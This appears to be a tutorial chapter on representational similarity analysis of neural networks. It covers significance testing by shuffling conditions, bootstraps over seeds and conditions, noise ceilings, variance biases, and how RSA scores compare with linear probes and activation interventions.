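The analyst can plot the score against sample size, using 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 inputs per condition, and add curves for an untrained network and for the label matrix. These extra curves matter because scores can rise or fall with sample size for reasons unrelated to the factors. For example, as the sample grows, the score of a network that represents only the label rises from 0.68 to 0.71 if the analyst correlates over all pairs, and the score of a random network falls towards zero if they use ordinary CKA.

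Averaging within conditions can produce a much steeper rise. Suppose colour and shape are equally strong, and position adds a variance of 1 in each of two further directions. For the same network, the estimated score is about 0.6 with 5 drawings per condition, 0.8 with 10 and 0.99 with 50. The analyst should increase the sample until the curve is flat, and compare networks only at the same sample size.

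## Judging whether a score is higher than chance

A network could score 0.3 because it represents colour and shape, because it arranges the drawings that way by chance, or because it preserves similarities already present in the pixels. A significance test addresses only the second possibility, so baselines are needed to address the third.

### Pairs are not independent observations

The usual p-value for a correlation treats every entry in the two lists as an independent observation, but distances that share an input are not independent. If one input has an unusual activation vector, all its distances are unusual. Eight conditions give 28 distances from only eight activation vectors, and each vector affects seven distances. With 500 inputs, each vector affects 499 of the 124,750 distances.

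This matters most when some inputs are far from everything else. Let $h_D$ and $h_M$ be the shares of the variance in the activation RDM and the model RDM that come from such differences between inputs. If the two RDMs are unrelated and these differences are the main source of chance agreement, the standard deviation of the score over $n$ inputs is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{h_D\, h_M}{n}}$$

With 500 inputs and both shares at one half, this gives a standard deviation of 0.022, so a score of 0.035 is 1.6 standard deviations above zero. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{124{,}750}$, or 0.0028, which would wrongly put the same score 12 standard deviations above zero.

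In a fully crossed design, $h_M$ is zero because every condition has the same average predicted distance to the others. The ordinary p-value can still be badly wrong, as in the coloured shapes example below.

### Shuffling the conditions

A permutation test compares the score with the scores that the same activations get when the condition labels are scrambled:

1. Calculate the score $r$ between the activation RDM and the model RDM.
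2. Put the conditions in a random order $\pi$, and reorder the rows and columns of the model RDM together, so that entry $M_{ij}$ becomes $M_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$.
3. Calculate the score $r_\pi$ with the reordered model RDM, repeating any search for the best layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times, for example 10,000, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with } r_\pi \ge r}{1 + B}$$

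Shuffling the 28 entries separately would be wrong, because it breaks up the distances that share a condition. For example, a network that represents only colour has a score of 0.75 against the mismatch count. The probability of a score this high is 0.00006 if we shuffle the entries, but 0.029 if we shuffle the conditions.

With few conditions, we can try every order instead of sampling. Eight conditions have $8! = 40{,}320$ orders, but many give the same prediction. Swapping the two colours and permuting the four shapes gives $2 \times 24 = 48$ orders that leave the mismatch counts unchanged, so only $40{,}320/48 = 840$ predictions are distinct. One of them is the original, so the p-value cannot be lower than $1/840$, about 0.0012.

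| Design | Orders | Distinct predictions | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 24 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 2 × 3 | 720 | 60 | 0.017 |
| 2 × 4 | 40,320 | 840 | 0.0012 |
| 3 × 3 | 362,880 | 5,040 | 0.0002 |

A design with two colours and two shapes can therefore never give a significant result. Nili and colleagues advise using at least seven stimuli because six stimuli have only 720 possible orders, and their toolbox requires 20. A design with crossed factors needs more conditions than the number of orders suggests.

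The next table gives exact one-sided p-values for the networks from earlier sections, all without noise. The author calculated them.

| Network | RSA score | p-value if pairs were independent | p-value from shuffling conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal strength | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0012 |
| colour stretched | 0.80 | 0.0000002 | 0.0012 |
| shape stretched | 0.49 | 0.004 | 0.0012 |
| colour only | 0.75 | 0.000002 | 0.029 |
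| shape only | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The first three networks have very different scores but the same p-value, because in each case no other prediction does as well as the original. The colour-only network scores higher than the shape-stretched one but has a larger p-value, because one shuffle in 35 keeps the four red drawings together, and every such shuffle gives the network the same score. The shape-only network separates all four shapes perfectly but fails the test against the two-factor prediction. Its p-value against the shape RDM alone would be 0.0095.

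If each condition has many inputs, the analyst has to decide whether to shuffle individual inputs or whole conditions. For example, with 800 drawings in eight conditions, a collapsed network that keeps only the label scores 0.71 over all pairs. Shuffling the drawings individually makes this score look highly significant, because the network does group drawings by label. Shuffling the eight conditions as blocks gives 0.71 every time, so the p-value is 1. The block shuffle is the right test of whether the network places conditions that share a colour or a shape closer together.

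### Resampling the conditions or the drawings

The analyst can use a bootstrap to estimate how much the score would vary with other conditions, which a permutation test does not show. The bootstrap treats the conditions in the study as a stand-in for a larger population. For each bootstrap sample, the analyst draws $n$ conditions from the original $n$ with replacement, builds both RDMs from them, and calculates the score. The standard deviation of the scores over a thousand or more samples estimates the standard error of the original score.

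Drawing with replacement repeats some conditions, and the distance between two copies of the red circle is zero in both RDMs. Every hypothesis predicts these zeros correctly, so keeping them would raise every score, just as including the diagonal would. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends leaving them out. With eight conditions, a sample contains on average 5.25 different conditions, and 3.5 of its 28 pairs compare a condition with itself.

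Bootstrapping over conditions makes sense only if there is a larger population of conditions to generalise to. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* mentions a study of finger movements that tested all five fingers, which left no others to sample. If the program can draw only two colours and four shapes, the eight conditions are also the whole population, and the uncertainty comes from the particular drawings. The analyst should then resample within each condition, for example by sampling 50 red circles with replacement from the original 50, before averaging the activations. These averages are noisier than the originals, which can lower the scores, so only the spread of the resampled scores is useful here. If the claim is about shapes in general, four shapes are too few for any resampling method, and the program needs to draw more kinds of shape.

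### Training seeds and new conditions

The random starting weights, set by a number called the seed, can also change the geometry and therefore the score. An analyst needs several runs with different seeds to draw conclusions about an architecture or a training method, much as a brain study needs several subjects.

A t-test on the scores from different runs accounts for variation between seeds but not between conditions. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* reports simulations of two models that predicted different RDMs but performed equally well across 1,000 conditions. Each simulated experiment used only a small sample of those conditions, so one model could look better by chance. Tests that considered only variation between subjects gave false positives more often as the number of subjects grew, reaching a rate of 60% with 40 subjects. For bootstrap tests that resampled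 the conditions, the rate stayed below the intended 5%.

Adding subjects makes a t-test across them more likely to find a false difference between models, because the subjects all see the same conditions. Averaging over subjects reduces the error that differs between them but not the error they share. For example, suppose the subjects are networks trained from different seeds, and the difference between two models' scores varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds and 0.03 between samples of conditions. If the true difference is zero, a t-test across seeds would wrongly find a difference about 17% of the time with five seeds and 61% with forty.

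To generalise to new subjects and new conditions together, an analyst might resample both at once. This overestimates the variance, because it counts the measurement noise three times. The proposed correction combines three bootstrap variances, written here for seeds instead of subjects:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = 2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seeds}} + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{conditions}}\right) - \hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

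Each of the first two terms contains the noise once, so doubling their sum counts it four times. Subtracting $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$, which contains it three times, leaves one. In simulations based on layers of the image classifier AlexNet, the corrected estimate was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 conditions. The bootstrap over conditions alone also needed about 40 conditions. With fewer, it overestimated the variance, which makes a test less likely to find real effects but does not produce false positives.

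The researchers recommend using a t-test with the bootstrap variance rather than reading the p-value directly from the bootstrap scores. If five runs all have positive scores, every average of resampled runs is also positive, so the result would be significant at any threshold under the direct method.

### What a baseline adds

Even a correctly calculated p-value below 0.001 is weak evidence that a network has learned the factors. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that physically very similar inputs tend to be similar in any representation, so even very different systems usually have positively correlated RDMs. The analyst needs to know what score to expect from a network that has learned nothing about the factors.

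An untrained network with the same architecture and random starting weights, scored with the same inputs, layer and measure, shows how much of the trained network's score comes from the architecture and inputs alone. The analyst should use several seeds and, where possible, compare each trained network with its own starting weights.

**Raw input features** can be scored without a network, using the pixel or word distances described earlier. For two-word descriptions such as "red circle", even an untrained network that adds a random vector for each word will score close to 1.00 in a wide layer. Training can hardly raise that score, so this input format cannot be used to test whether the network has learned the factors.

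**Rival model RDMs**, such as the label matrix, are still necessary because training can raise the score for two factors simply by teaching the network to group inputs by label.

### Tiny p-values in a world model

A study from May 2026 shows why these baselines matter. A world model is a network that learns to predict how its surroundings will change after an action. Fang (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, trained a small one on the views of an agent moving at random through an empty room on a grid. Fang then took 500 states and calculated the cosine similarity between the network's 32-number codes for every pair. The predicted similarity for position was

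$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + |x_i - x_j| + |y_i - y_j|}$$

and for direction it was 1 if the agent faced the same way in both states and 0 otherwise. The scores are Spearman correlations.

| Training steps | Position | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.072 | 0.069 |
| 5,000 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | 0.229 | 0.051 |
| 100,000 | 0.165 | 0.035 |

The study treats the 124,750 pairs as the sample size and reports $p < 10^{-30}$ even for the lowest score, 0.035 for direction. That is only 0.006 above the 0.029 scored by an encoder with random weights, while position rose well above this untrained level. Fang warns against reading the small p-values for direction as large effects and treats position as the main evidence.

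The evidence for position is good but much weaker than $10^{-30}$ suggests. The final score over three seeds was 0.144 ± 0.037. If 0.037 is the standard deviation between seeds and the baseline is exactly 0.029, a t-test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. The peak at 10,000 steps appeared in all three seeds and averaged 0.21.

The baseline needs more care. Fang uses 0.029 for both position and direction, although an untrained encoder will generally score differently against different predictions. The paper's table of scores lists the random baseline as approximately zero. Shuffled labels would give that score, but an untrained encoder might not.

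Repeated states may also have raised all the scores. Fang describes the grid as 19 × 19, but also says that a room with 196 open cells has about five times as many positions, which suggests the standard 8 × 8 room with 36 open cells. With four directions per cell, there are only 144 states, so a sample of 500 must contain many repeats. Two copies of the same state have a similarity of 1 in the network and in both predictions, as repeated conditions do in a bootstrap. If the agent visited all 144 states equally often, the author estimates that these pairs alone would add about 0.02 to each score. This could account for most of the untrained encoder's 0.029 and more than half of the final direction score. Testing each state once would remove the effect.

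Fang attributes the low direction scores to the prediction having only two values. This limits the score, but not nearly enough to explain scores this low. With four equally common directions, a network that always placed states with the same direction closest together would still reach 0.75.

### How high a score could be

A score of 0.6 may be disappointing or close to the best possible, depending on the noise. Neuroscientists therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the score the true model would be expected to reach. Measurement noise and differences between subjects keep it below 1. Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound on this ceiling. For a Pearson correlation, they first standardise each subject's RDM to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The upper bound is the average correlation between each subject's RDM and the mean RDM of all subjects. No single prediction can score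 higher than that mean, which benefits from including each subject's own noise. The lower bound is the average correlation between each subject's RDM and the mean RDM of the other subjects.

If every two subjects' RDMs have the same correlation $c$, the bounds for $N$ subjects are

$$\text{upper} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)c}{N}}, \qquad \text{lower} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(N-2)c}{N-1}}}$$

With five subjects and $c = 0.6$, they are 0.82 and 0.72. Both approach $\sqrt{c}$, or 0.77, as the number of subjects grows.

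One deterministic network has no measurement noise on a fixed set of inputs, so the ceiling for a Pearson correlation is 1. A score of 0.80 means the prediction is wrong about something, even if only the relative strength of the factors. If the analyst averages over a sample of drawings, they can check how stable the result is by splitting the drawings into two halves and correlating the RDMs from each half.

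The analyst can also calculate the two bounds across training seeds instead of subjects. This shows how well any single prediction could describe all the runs, but differences between seeds are real differences in geometry rather than measurement error. Suppose one run produces the colour-stretched network and another the shape-stretched one. Their RDMs have a correlation of −0.13, which gives an upper bound of 0.66. The mismatch count scores 0.80 and 0.49, an average of 0.65, which is almost the best any single prediction can do. Yet a regression with separate weights for each run fits both networks perfectly. A low ceiling across seeds is therefore a reason to fit each run separately before concluding that the hypothesis can't fit the data any better.

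### Testing whether one model RDM beats another

If one model RDM has a significant score and another does not, that is not evidence that the first is better, because the difference between their scores may be due to chance. Shuffling the labels cannot test this difference. As Nili and colleagues explain, shuffling simulates the case where neither model RDM is related to the activations, but testing the difference requires simulating the case where both are equally related to them.

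The test should use the difference between the two scores,

$$\Delta = r(D, M_1) - r(D, M_2)$$

calculated separately for each run or bootstrap sample. Here are invented scores for five seeds.

| Seed | Colour and shape | Colour alone | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

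The mean difference is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.007, so a paired t-test gives $t = 5.7$ and a two-sided p-value of 0.005. Treating the two columns as unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.5, because the scores vary far more between seeds than between predictions. A signed-rank test, which uses only the signs and ranks of the differences, cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.06 with five seeds.

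This result applies to new seeds but only to the same conditions. To extend it to new conditions, the analyst resamples the existing ones, calculates both scores on each sample, and uses the variance of $\Delta$ in the corrected formula above. The test statistic is $\Delta/\hat\sigma$, and its degrees of freedom are one less than the number of seeds or conditions, whichever is smaller. If either prediction has fitted weights, each bootstrap sample needs its own cross-validation. All copies of a condition must then stay on the same side of the split, or the weights will be tested on conditions that helped to fit them.

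Comparing every pair among five model RDMs takes ten tests, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The analyst can avoid most of these tests by naming the main hypothesis and its strongest rival in advance.

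## Where the score and the network's computation come apart

The distances between a network's activations can reflect the generative factors even if its output does not depend on them, and the output can depend on a factor that hardly affects the distances. An analyst who treats the RSA score as a measure of what the network computes can therefore overestimate or underestimate a factor's role in the output.

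### Factors that take up little variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on a task that made two features equally important. The input was a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The features were independent, and each had its own output. The trained network computed both with perfect accuracy on new inputs.

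The researchers then regressed the last hidden layer's activations on each feature to measure how much of the variance that feature explained. The easy feature explained far more than the hard one. The variance explained by the easy feature also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was improving at the hard one.

This affects RSA directly. If two features occupy orthogonal subspaces, each one's share of the variance they produce is also its share of the average squared distance they produce. Suppose both are binary, balanced and independent. Changing the easy feature adds $a$ to the squared distance, and changing the hard one adds $b$. Over a large sample, the correlation between the activation RDM and the RDM for the hard feature alone is then

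$$r = \frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

This is 0.71 when the two are equally strong, 0.24 when the easy feature adds four times as much, and 0.05 when it adds twenty times as much. (With only eight coloured shapes, a ratio of nine to one was enough to make the score for shape negative.)

The network can still use a feature with so little variance, because the next layer can compensate with larger weights. Lampinen and colleagues checked that the network did use both features. For each feature, they used the regression to predict the activations with the feature present and with it absent, then added multiples of the difference to the activations for each test input. This could flip the network's answer about either feature for every input, and it changed the answer about the other feature only when the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one.

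Difficulty explains only part of the gap. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap shrank but did not close. Part of the remaining gap arose because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. It can compute the odd-or-even answer from various combinations of the four digits, and its activations may reflect those combinations more than the answer itself. When the researchers counted the variance due to every pattern of the relevant digits, the gap disappeared, but only in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

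Features present in 10% of the training inputs accounted for less of the variance in the activations than equally difficult features present in 50%. In transformers that output several features in sequence, features earlier in the output tended to account for more variance, as did features with more possible values.

A fixed adjustment cannot correct for the bias, because its direction can change. In one experiment, image classifiers had to identify an object's colour, texture and shape. Ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly in the layer that pools information across the image, while ResNets, which have shortcut connections between layers, represented shape most strongly. For both kinds of network, colour was the easiest to learn and shape the hardest.

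### When networks that do the same job look different

The same bias distorts comparisons between networks. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found in *What shapes feature representations?* that networks trained to report both an easy and a hard feature were most similar to networks that used only the easy one. Easy features also led to more consistent representations across training runs.

Lampinen and colleagues later trained networks on many pairs of features, with five runs for each pair, and compared the networks using Euclidean distances and a Pearson correlation. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features could appear less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. Cosine distance gave similar results.

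This could happen if each network's RDM combines a pattern common to all the networks with a part specific to its own training run. The correlation between two networks is then the product of their correlations with the common pattern. If easy networks correlate with the common pattern at 0.9 and hard ones at 0.5, two hard networks correlate with each other at 0.25, but a hard network and an easy one correlate at 0.45.

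A low score can correctly reflect that a network makes little use of a factor. Hermann and Lampinen trained image classifiers on pictures in which colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly, so either was enough. The networks favoured colour, and in some layers shape was harder to decode than it had been before training. The score alone does not distinguish this case from one in which the network uses a factor that accounts for little of the variance in its activations.

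*Representation biases* (2025) argues that analyzing representations can still give some understanding of a network despite findings like these, because the features that are easy to find do play a causal role. On this view, a network that computes both an easy and a hard feature looks like one that computes only the easy feature because the two networks share part of their computation. Complete understanding is harder, since researchers may miss important features unless they already know what to look for.

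This is less of a problem when the analyst has the program that generated the data, because the program supplies a list of factors to test. The list may still be incomplete, since a network can compute intermediate features, such as combinations of the four digits, that are not variables in the program.

### Geometry that the task leaves free

Variance biases arise from how networks learn. A more basic problem is that a task may not determine the geometry at all. *Not all solutions are created equal* showed this in linear networks, using the random walks described in the first section. The mathematics behind those walks explains when a task leaves the geometry undetermined.

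In a two-layer linear network, the hidden activations for an input $x$ are $W_1x$, and the output is $W_2W_1x$. If $Q$ is any invertible matrix, we can replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ without changing the output. But with the inputs as the columns of $X$, the Gram matrix of the hidden layer becomes

$$G = X^{\top}W_1^{\top}\,Q^{\top}Q\,W_1X$$

If $Q$ is a rotation, $G$ stays the same, but most other choices of $Q$ change it. The study identifies four types of solution, all of which fit the training data as well as possible.

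| Type of solution | What it also minimises | Gram matrix of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| general linear | nothing | largely free |
| least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ | largely free |
| minimum representation norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | fixed by the training data |
| minimum weight norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | fixed by the training data |

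The first two types allow almost any arrangement of the hidden layer that keeps the information the output needs. To illustrate this, the researchers found weights that solved a task about a hierarchy of items while arranging the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant.

In a minimum representation-norm solution, the Gram matrix of the hidden layer is the matrix square root of the Gram matrix of the outputs, so the hidden layer's geometry reflects the task. In a minimum weight-norm solution, the geometry also reflects the statistics of the inputs, so it can differ between the two types of solution.

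Suppose each of the eight drawings of coloured shapes has its own input unit, and the network has one output unit for each colour and each shape. The Gram matrix of the outputs is then the shared-factor matrix. The two types of minimum-norm solution coincide for these inputs. A change of colour adds 1 to the squared distance in the hidden layer, and a change of shape adds $\sqrt{2}$. Every training run that reaches such a solution has an RSA score of 0.97 against the mismatch count.

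Other networks can give the same answers and have very different scores. The author calculated the scores below.

| The network reports | Hidden layer | RSA score |
|---|---|---|
| colour and shape | smallest weights | 0.97 |
| colour and shape | smallest weights, plus one unconnected unit | −0.31 |
| colour | smallest weights | 0.75 |
| colour | both factors at equal strength | 1.00 |

The unconnected unit has no outgoing weights, so it cannot affect the output. Its activation is 3 for drawings whose answer is "yes" under the earlier mixed rule, and 0 for the rest. The network with this unit outputs both factors perfectly but has the lowest score, while the network with the highest score does not use shape information from its hidden layer.

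Fitting a weight for each factor does not solve the problem by itself. For the network with the unconnected unit, the regression gives colour a weight of −2 and shape a weight of −4.6. Adding an RDM for the mixed rule recovers the true weights of 1 and 1.41, but the analyst would have to guess that this rule was relevant.

A better remedy in such a small network is to project the activations onto the directions that the output weights read before computing the distances. This changes the score of −0.31 to 0.97 and the score of 1.00 to 0.75. Projecting this way is harder in a transformer, where many later components read from the same residual stream.

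### When a network is likely to have a task-specific geometry

Good performance does not show which type of solution a network has reached. In the linear networks, the researchers proved that minimising the error on a second dataset still leaves the geometry free. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not fix it either. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

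This depends only on the overall map from input to output, so all least-squares solutions are equally robust. Noise in the weights has a different effect. If the researchers scale the noise in each layer appropriately, the expected loss over $P$ training inputs is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2 + \text{constant}\right)$$

Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise it. A network that has to tolerate noisy weights therefore has to use a task-specific geometry.

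Nonlinear networks trained on handwritten digits behaved similarly. The networks started from small random weights, and their hidden layers were then changed without changing the output, for example by adding unconnected units or duplicating existing ones. Without noise, these expanded networks had the same test accuracy as the originals. With noise added to the weights, their accuracy fell faster than that of the originals, although duplicated units averaged out some of the noise.

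Small starting weights and penalties on weight size both favour solutions with small norms, where the geometry is more likely to reflect the task. The training method is therefore part of the evidence, and a report should state the scale of the starting weights and any weight penalty. The theory does not guarantee that ordinary training reaches such a solution, so the analyst still needs to compare several training runs.

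### Whether a matching geometry identifies a mechanism

Philosophers have raised a related objection to the use of RSA in neuroscience. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, considers the claim that image classifiers explain how the brain recognises objects. In a mechanistic explanation, the model's parts and the causal relations between them must correspond to those in the brain. Researchers often cite high RSA scores as evidence that they do.

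Grujičić argues that RSA scores are compatible with more than one mechanism, partly because different distance measures depend on different properties of the activity. Correlation distance ignores the average level of activity across a population of neurons, whereas Euclidean distance includes it. Choosing a measure therefore means assuming something about what later brain areas respond to, and researchers rarely test that assumption.

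She illustrates this with an fMRI study by Ramírez and colleagues of the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces. The study compared the hypothesis that each neuron there prefers faces seen from a single angle with the hypothesis that each neuron responds alike to mirror-image views. The data favoured the single-view hypothesis when analysed with correlation distance, but did not distinguish between the hypotheses when analysed with Euclidean distance.

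Many combinations of individual neurons' responses produce the same geometry, whatever the distance measure. Two systems can also have the same geometry while responding to different properties, as the earlier experiments with confounded inputs showed.

This second point applies fully to artificial networks, but the first is easier to deal with because the analyst can inspect the weights. If a unit in the next layer computes $w \cdot x$, adding the same amount $a$ to every activation changes its result by

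$$a\sum_k w_k$$

If the weights into each unit of the next layer add up to zero, the average activation across the current layer's units has no effect on the next layer, so a distance measure can reasonably leave it out. Otherwise, the average may affect the computation.

Grujičić also suggests testing whether networks with more similar geometries perform more similarly, for example by making similar kinds of error. Bo and colleagues' comparison of 19 vision models, described earlier, is close to this test. Grujičić regards direct interventions on the neurons as the gold standard.

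### The case for RSA as a test of geometry

These objections are strongest when an analyst uses RSA to infer a mechanism. They are much weaker when the analyst claims only that the distances between a given set of inputs at a given layer follow the generative factors. That claim can be true even if the network does not use every factor, and it can be worth testing for its own sake.

One reason, which Grujičić accepts, is that geometry affects how a system treats new inputs. If the activations for a new picture fall near those for animals, they will tend to affect later processing in similar ways, and the system will probably classify the picture as an animal.

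The geometry of a network's representations also affects what later classifiers learn from them. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature, which predicted the new label equally well. The classifiers relied on the two features equally when both were weakly predictive, but increasingly preferred the easy one as both became more predictive. The easy feature, which accounted for more of the variance in the activations, therefore had more influence on later learning, even though the original networks had classified both features perfectly.

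*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that as its measure of representational similarity approached 1, the probability that two representations were functionally similar also approached 1. But functional similarity was often high even when representational similarity was low.

This result is compatible with the one for linear networks, where the same hidden layer can support different functions, if "function" means something different in each. Any readout of a given type can get the same information from two identical hidden layers, but each network may have learned a different readout. Representational similarity can therefore be good evidence about what a later layer could compute without showing which of those computations it performs.

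*Contravariance Theory* (2026) distinguishes weak alignment, in which a linear regression can predict one network's activations from another's, from strong alignment, in which the networks' individual axes match. It proves the two equivalent for a canonicalised version of RSA. The theory concerns minimal solutions to hard tasks, which fits with the fixed geometry of minimum-norm linear networks. But an analyst using ordinary RSA on a network of unknown type cannot assume the result applies.

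### What a linear probe adds

In the four networks above, a linear probe (the kind of classifier or regression used for decoding in earlier sections) would recover shape from every hidden layer except that of the colour-naming network with the smallest weights. It would succeed with the unconnected unit present, where the RSA score was −0.31, and in the network that keeps shape but never uses it.

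Probes can decode features even from an untrained network. Lampinen and colleagues decoded their easy feature from one with at least 98% accuracy. Hermann and Lampinen built large letters out of small copies of other letters and showed them to an untrained image classifier. Separate probes on the last convolutional layer identified the large letter and the small ones, each with more than 60% accuracy, when chance was 4.3%. After the network was trained to identify either the large letter or the small ones, it still contained information about the other, but less than before.

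A successful probe therefore shows that the information is available, but not that training put it there or that the network needs it.

### Testing two interacting agents with probes and interventions

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) combined probes with interventions on a transformer. The data came from two simple agents, each with its own hidden state. An agent receives a symbol, emits another, and updates its state at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbol it received. Each agent's output becomes the other's input. The transformer saw sequences of up to eight pairs of symbols and learned to predict the next pair.

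A perfect observer would keep a belief state for each agent. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that if the beliefs about the agents start out independent, they stay independent, provided one of the beliefs also includes its agent's latest action. A network can therefore store them separately without losing information, as with the five hidden processes described earlier.

In one version of the experiment, linear probes recovered both belief states with an $R^2$ of at least 0.83 before any training and at least 0.998 after 50,000 training steps. The starting value is probably high because each belief depends heavily on the most recent symbols, which even a random network passes on. When the researchers paired the activations with beliefs from the wrong sequences, the probes explained almost nothing, so the 0.83 was not due to overfitting.

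To find out whether the network used the beliefs, the researchers replaced one agent's belief with the belief from another sequence. They first fitted the activation vector $h$ as a sum of contributions from the beliefs $b_f$:

$$h \approx c + \sum_f E_f\, b_f$$

They then added $E_f(b'_f - b_f)$ to the activations after the last layer, where $b'_f$ is the new belief, and let the network make its prediction. If the network uses the two beliefs separately, the prediction should match that of a perfect observer who has changed their mind about only one agent. Let $p_{\text{edited}}$ and $p_{\text{clean}}$ be the network's predictions with and without the edit, and $p^*$ the observer's prediction. The researchers measured success as

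$$1 - \frac{\text{KL}(p_{\text{edited}}\,\Vert\,p^*)}{\text{KL}(p_{\text{clean}}\,\Vert\,p^*)}$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A value of 1 means the edit worked perfectly, and 0 means it had no useful effect.

The edits closed between 97% and 99% of the gap. Partial edits gave predictions close to those for a belief between the old one and the new one. These results are much stronger evidence that the network uses the beliefs than the probes gave. However, only a normalisation and the output layer came after the edit, so the experiment tests only the last step of the computation and does not show how earlier layers arrived at the beliefs.

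The method failed for some agents. In two loops that included a process called the simple nonunifilar source, the edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three of four cases. In the fourth, the edit left the prediction further from the target than it would have been with no edit. The researchers do not yet know why.

### Why the probe's directions can mislead

Ehrlich and colleagues could not simply reverse the probe to make their edits. The probe predicts beliefs from activations, whereas the edit needs a regression in the other direction. The difference is easiest to see for a single number $b$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, the two directions are

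$$e = \frac{\text{Cov}(h, b)}{\text{Var}(b)}, \qquad w \propto \Sigma^{-1}e$$

Here $e$ is the direction in which the activations move when $b$ changes, and $w$ is the direction that the probe reads. The inverse covariance magnifies low-variance directions. In the experiments, the probes sometimes used low-variance directions that reflected the belief but had little effect on the output. The two kinds of subspace were almost at right angles, with a mean overlap of 0.05.

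High-variance directions in the activations dominate an RSA score, so RSA can miss an important factor that accounts for little of the variance. A probe can find such a factor, but it may do so through a direction that the network doesn't use.

A low RSA score can also come from a mistake in the prediction. When the researchers hid one agent's symbols, the observer could no longer keep separate beliefs about the two agents. In an example with five-state agents, hiding the symbols raised the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the ideal beliefs from 8 to about 22. Transformers trained on five versions of this process needed 16 dimensions on average when they saw both agents' symbols, and 27 or 28 when they saw only one agent's. A factored model RDM would be the wrong hypothesis for the transformers that saw only one agent's symbols, even though two separate agents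 still generated the data.

### Which method to use, and when

The best order of methods depends on what the analyst wants to know. RSA is enough to test whether the distances match the generative structure. An analyst who only wants to know whether the network uses a factor can skip RSA and use a probe followed by an intervention. A full account needs RSA, a probe and an intervention.

The analyst should run the probe first because it is quick to apply at every layer and can detect factors with little variance. The analyst should also run it on the untrained network and on shuffled factor values.

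The next step is to apply RSA at the layers where the probe succeeds. The RDM regression described earlier, with likely intermediate features added, shows how strongly the network represents each factor.

The intervention comes last because the analyst first needs to know what to change and where. The edit should follow the regression from factors to activations, and the analyst should check that it changes only the expected output. A random edit of the same size is a useful control.

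| Probe finds the factor | Weight in the RDM regression | Edit changes the output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | large | yes | the network uses the factor, which also shapes its geometry |
| yes | small | yes | the network uses the factor but gives it little variance |
| yes | large | no | later layers ignore the factor here |
| no | near zero | not tested | the factor is absent or encoded nonlinearly |

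The third result needs a further check, because a transformer can store the same information at several token positions. If the analyst edits the encoded shape at one position, later layers may still read the original shape from another. Editing every position at once, or starting from an earlier layer, would help show whether the network uses shape.
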